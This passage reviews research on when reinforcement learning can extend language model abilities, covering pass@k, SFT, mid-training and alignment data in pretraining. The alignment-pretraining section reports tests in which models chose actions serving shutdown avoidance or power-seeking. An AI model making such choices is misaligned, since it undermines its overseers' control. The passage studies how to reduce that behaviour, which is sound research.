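These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, so there were few problems that the base models couldn't already solve but could learn to. Yuan and colleagues tested skills that pretraining could not have covered in full, and trained on combinations of them that were hard but possible. The Qwen models that learned nothing in Qu's experiment faced problems that were too hard for them, so they had no successes to reinforce.

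### Where the results still conflict

Success rates before training don't fully explain the results. *Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues', because one model needed examples of combining skills and the other apparently did not. The Llama model's background in code may account for this difference, but nobody has tested both models on the same task.

It is also unclear why models trained with reinforcement learning stop solving some problems they could solve before. The theory of coverage gives a reason why a model can't learn from successes it never samples, but not why it would forget others. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause this loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model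 solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the fine-tuned model and 63.2% for the starting model.

Most of the new abilities in these experiments are longer combinations of familiar steps. Problems that call for a different method have been harder, and models in *OMEGA* still scored near zero on most of them after reinforcement learning. Models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) learned coding tasks on which they had almost never succeeded, and they could combine the skills involved. But they still scored near zero when a simulation behaved in a qualitatively new way, such as following a perfectly periodic path.

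This limit isn't permanent, because training changes what a model can reach. Training on problems with two functions, for example, prepared Yuan and colleagues' model for problems with four. A long series of such steps could take a model far beyond anything its base version would produce in a feasible number of attempts. These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters and runs that are short by the standards of leading companies, so they provide little evidence about how far the largest runs have gone.

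### Behaviour without a correct answer

Pass@k is undefined for most of the behavior that alignment training targets, because there is no single correct way to comfort someone or explain a risk. One could instead count a prompt as solved if at least one of k responses scores above some threshold on a reward model. But as k grows, the highest-scoring response is more likely to be one the reward model overrates, as in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. A base model might then seem to catch up with the RL-trained model merely because more samples gave it more chances to produce an overrated response. Human judges would be more reliable, but with 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts, they would have to read 100,000 texts for every model tested.

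The advice to train at the edge of competence probably carries over to preference training, which also needs some good responses to reinforce. Combinations of skills may also need their own training. For example, a model that has learned separately to admit uncertainty and to answer briefly might still not do both at once. Here a reward model has an advantage over Qu's strict check, because it can give partial credit to a response that does only one of the two.

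Loss of variety could do more harm when a model gives advice or writes stories than when it solves math problems, because these requests have many good answers and people differ in which they prefer. In mathematics, a model that keeps only one correct method still gets the right answer.

For harmful behaviour, the equivalent of pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is harmful. Suppose training reduces the rate of harmful responses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Average behaviour looks far better, but someone who tries 10,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting a harmful response. If reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability among responses the model could already produce, developers should expect some harmful responses to remain possible and test for them with many attempts per prompt.

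## Preparing a model before reinforcement learning

If a model rarely produces good responses, its developer can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on example responses, continuing its pretraining on selected text, or changing the original pretraining data. These methods often work, but most of them require demonstrations, computation or help from a better model at this earlier stage.

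### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning needs very little data when the model only has to learn what kind of response to give. Razin and colleagues needed demonstrations for 1% of the inputs in one dataset, and 100 worked sequences were enough to prepare Qu's small models for reinforcement learning. Long mathematical reasoning usually takes far more data. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

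When GRPO began, the fine-tuned model already earned about 60% of the available reward on its training problems. Two methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning from the outset started near zero, and neither passed 30% in 500 steps. The fine-tuned model averaged 33.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 43.7% afterwards.

This approach still depends on a strong model. DeepSeek-R1 had already generated the solutions, after expensive training, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. On-policy distillation also depends on a strong teacher model.

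### When more fine-tuning makes the final model worse

Companies often give SFT and reinforcement learning to separate teams, and the first team hands over whichever model scores highest. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that this model may not be the one that performs best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters using SFT and GRPO, which took more than a million GPU-hours. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

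A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the same solutions eight times instead of twice scored higher after SFT but lower after reinforcement learning. Some repetition helped, though, since two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. Short solutions also made SFT scores misleading. Because they resemble what the model already writes, its score rose quickly during SFT, but it often ended up scoring lower than a model trained on solutions of varied length.

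Kang and colleagues suggest that too much fine-tuning limits exploration. This is consistent with GRPO's reliance on groups of answers with mixed scores, since a model that has memorised one way to solve each problem produces fewer such groups.

They tested two better predictors of the final score. One is the loss on held-out solutions, which rises when a model starts to memorise its examples. The other is pass@64, which they estimated from n = 256 responses per problem with the formula

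pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where c is the number of correct responses and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts adds only 0.4% to the average under pass@1 but 25% under pass@64. Four successes add 1.6% and 69%. Pass@64 therefore gives much more weight to the occasional successes that reinforcement learning can build on.

The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with the score after reinforcement learning. The first two columns compare different amounts of training on one dataset, and the last two compare different selections of examples.

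| Measure after SFT | Llama, amount | Mistral, amount | Llama, selection | Mistral, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no entries in the last two columns because losses on different kinds of solution aren't comparable. Sampling 256 responses per problem takes a lot of compute, but a single reinforcement learning run in this study took up to five days.

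SFT may not be worth doing for some models. It raised Qwen3-4B's score considerably, but the score after reinforcement learning stayed about the same, and repeated passes over the SFT data lowered that later score. Qwen's pretraining data may already have included similar solutions. All of these experiments used mathematics, so they don't show whether pass@64 under a reward model would predict the result of preference training.

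### Demonstrations only where the model fails

A developer can need fewer demonstrations by using them only for problems the model can't solve. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang et al., 2025) sorted 1,000 questions by how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved them in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains than supervised fine-tuning on questions the model already solved fairly often. Supervised fine-tuning helped more on questions the model had never solved, but it also made the model fail some questions it used to get right.

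The ReLIFT method runs GRPO as usual and identifies problems for which every response in the group is wrong. For each one, it takes a solution from DeepSeek-R1, checks the final answer, and stores the solution in a buffer. When the buffer holds a full batch, ReLIFT runs one step of SFT on it and returns to GRPO. The SFT steps become less frequent as the model improves.

ReLIFT averaged 52.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for GRPO alone and about 51% for SFT followed by GRPO. It used 8,640 demonstrations instead of 46,000, and 416 GPU-hours instead of 456 for the less compute-intensive of two versions of SFT followed by GRPO. Filling the buffer with random easier problems gave lower accuracy and longer responses.

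Limozin and colleagues later showed that the comparison was probably unfair. To save memory, training software splits each batch into parts and adds up their gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library, discarded all but the first part's gradient, so much of the data had no effect on SFT. ReLIFT ran on different software. Ma and colleagues haven't released their exact SFT settings, so nobody outside the team can confirm that the bug affected their baseline.

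With the bug fixed, SFT alone averaged 52.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, and SFT followed by GRPO reached 57.0%. ReLIFT scored 48.8% when Limozin and colleagues reran it. SFT followed by only 50 steps of GRPO reached 55.6%, using about 40% of ReLIFT's training computation.

ReLIFT needs fewer demonstrations, which may still be an advantage. Limozin and colleagues used all 46,000 solutions for SFT and didn't test the corrected version with 8,640. The difference would matter if human experts had to write the solutions, as they might for tasks that no existing model does well. ReLIFT might also help if used after a proper SFT stage, but neither team tried this.

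### Mid-training

Mid-training uses far more text than SFT, often billions of tokens, and changes the model more deeply. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) used it to make a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning as well as a Qwen model does. When trained directly with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to begin its responses with an empty answer box and then repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B improved steadily under the same training.

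The choice of training text made a large difference. Llama gained substantially from reinforcement learning after training on 20 billion tokens from one filtered collection of mathematical web pages, but gained little and fell back into repetition after training on the same amount from another. Adding long worked solutions improved the final scores but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden jumps in response length. Wang and colleagues stabilized it with a more detailed prompt and a length limit that rose in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

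As with SFT, scores taken before reinforcement learning did not reflect the full benefit of more training. Checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about equally well, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after reinforcement learning.

The final mid-training recipe used 220 billion tokens, and the best version of the model matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, mid-training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 100 times the computation Limozin and colleagues' shortened sequence used, including SFT, to train a model more than twice as large. Mid-training also relied on DeepSeek models, whose distilled solutions made up 30% of the last 20 billion tokens.

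Mid-training can also work with fewer tokens. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning alone left most base models near zero on AIME. However, much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. For one 8-billion-parameter model, mid-training on mathematics raised the mathematics average from 9.0 to 36.4.

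The mid-training data also affected what the models could learn later. When it included science, scores on graduate-level science questions rose by 17 to 28 points during reinforcement learning. Changing the mix of problems used in reinforcement learning moved results by less than 2 points. Mid-training altered more than 90% of a model's weights, while reinforcement learning altered only about 5%. The reinforcement learning updates followed much the same pattern whether or not mid-training had come first, but whether they succeeded depended on the model's starting point.

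A model can sometimes write its own mid-training data. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model trained on solutions it had written using several strategies, then went through reinforcement learning. Its average pass@64 was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% after reinforcement learning alone. This method does not require a stronger teacher, but the model must already be able to write useful solutions.

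Studies of AI agents have found similar results. In *MidTool* (2026), models with mid-training on tool use learned faster during reinforcement learning. The other models nearly caught up on the training reward but still did worse on tool-use tests from outside the training environment. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also found that agents reached higher final performance if they had first learned from the results of their own actions, without rewards, than if they had only imitated experts. The evidence on software engineering is more limited. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model kept a two-point lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning, but that is too few steps to measure a gain.

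More preparation doesn't always lead to larger gains from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped most, by more than 22 points on their hardest problems, when pretraining had covered difficult material only partly.

### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also use pretraining to make desired behaviour more likely. The idea goes back to Korbak and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Their main method, conditional training, labels passages of pretraining text as good or bad according to an automatic score. The model learns from both kinds, and users can ask for the good kind by putting its label in the prompt. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that models trained this way from the start resisted adversarial prompts better than models trained this way only for the last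 330 million tokens.

Later projects wrote new training text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, so the model trains on examples of refusal long before preference training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled test. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. To measure alignment, they described a situation to each model and offered it two actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power.

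The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training text. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate only to 31%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the test questions, which could have inflated the effect, but misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents.

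The difference remained after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2.15 million conversations and direct preference optimization (DPO) on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Adding the documents late was nearly as effective and took much less compute than a full training run, which used about 20,000 GPU-hours. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of synthetic documents in the last 1% of training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points in both cases.

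We can infer little about rare behaviours from these results. A model that picks the aligned action 55% of the time already produces plenty of aligned actions for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than producing a good response unprompted. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this, with less encouraging results. Alignment documents in mid-training helped when the later training fully specified the desired behaviour, but even small mistakes in that later training could undo the benefit. Models also made much less use of the motives described in the documents when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. The paper cites earlier work in which some effects did persist through reinforcement learning, so the outcome probably depends on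 the details of both stages. For now, alignment data seems useful when added to preference training, but not as a replacement for it.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Some researchers have tried to use reinforcement learning during pretraining, with rewards based on ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before it predicts the next token and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text, so no one has to write problems or check answers.

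*RLP* (2025) uses a graded reward, which measures how much the reasoning z helps to predict the next token x from the text before it:

r = log P(x | text, z) − log P(x | text)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Two pieces of reasoning rarely earn the same reward, so training avoids the problem of uniform groups. RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%.

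The method needs far more generated text than ordinary pretraining. If a model wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each prediction, it would have to generate 200 million tokens to cover a million tokens of text. RLP was also applied to a finished base model, so its reported gain doesn't show that a model could learn language this way. The approach may still prepare a model for later training. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generally earned higher rewards in its final reinforcement learning stage when it had received more reinforcement learning during mid-training.

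### How early reinforcement learning can start

Bansal and colleagues left pretraining unchanged and tested how early in it ordinary reinforcement learning becomes useful. Reinforcement learning produced early gains on GSM8K after their small model had been pretrained on 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of that size. From 10 billion tokens on, applying GRPO directly to the base model matched SFT followed by GRPO, even though the direct approach used no worked solutions.

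The runs that failed at that stage were hard to spot. A failed run and a successful one had almost identical reward curves during training, but the failed one learned mainly to format its answers and barely improved on the test.

The early gains weaken the claim that reinforcement learning needs a strong base model, if "strong" means large or fully pretrained. They don't contradict the theory of coverage. The checkpoint's success rate was about 2%, and the runs sampled 32 responses per problem. If every problem were equally hard, 48% of these groups of 32 would contain at least one success, which is plenty to learn from. The success rate at the start of training was probably lower, because the 2% figure comes from prompts with eight worked examples, which the training prompts lacked. A small reward for correct formatting may have helped the model start learning.

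Pretraining had also prepared the model unusually well. High-quality mathematics made up 20% of the text, or roughly 800 million of the first 4 billion tokens.

Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. SFT also reduced scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed might therefore come from earlier fine-tuning, though 32 attempts is too few to settle the question. With one worked solution per problem, averaging SFT and reinforcement learning updates at every step gave the best pass@32 of any method, but a lower pass@1 than SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

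On competition mathematics, direct reinforcement learning performed worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning at every stage of pretraining. Extra mathematical text in pretraining narrowed the gap. Harder problems therefore still required better preparation, through either worked solutions or more pretraining data.
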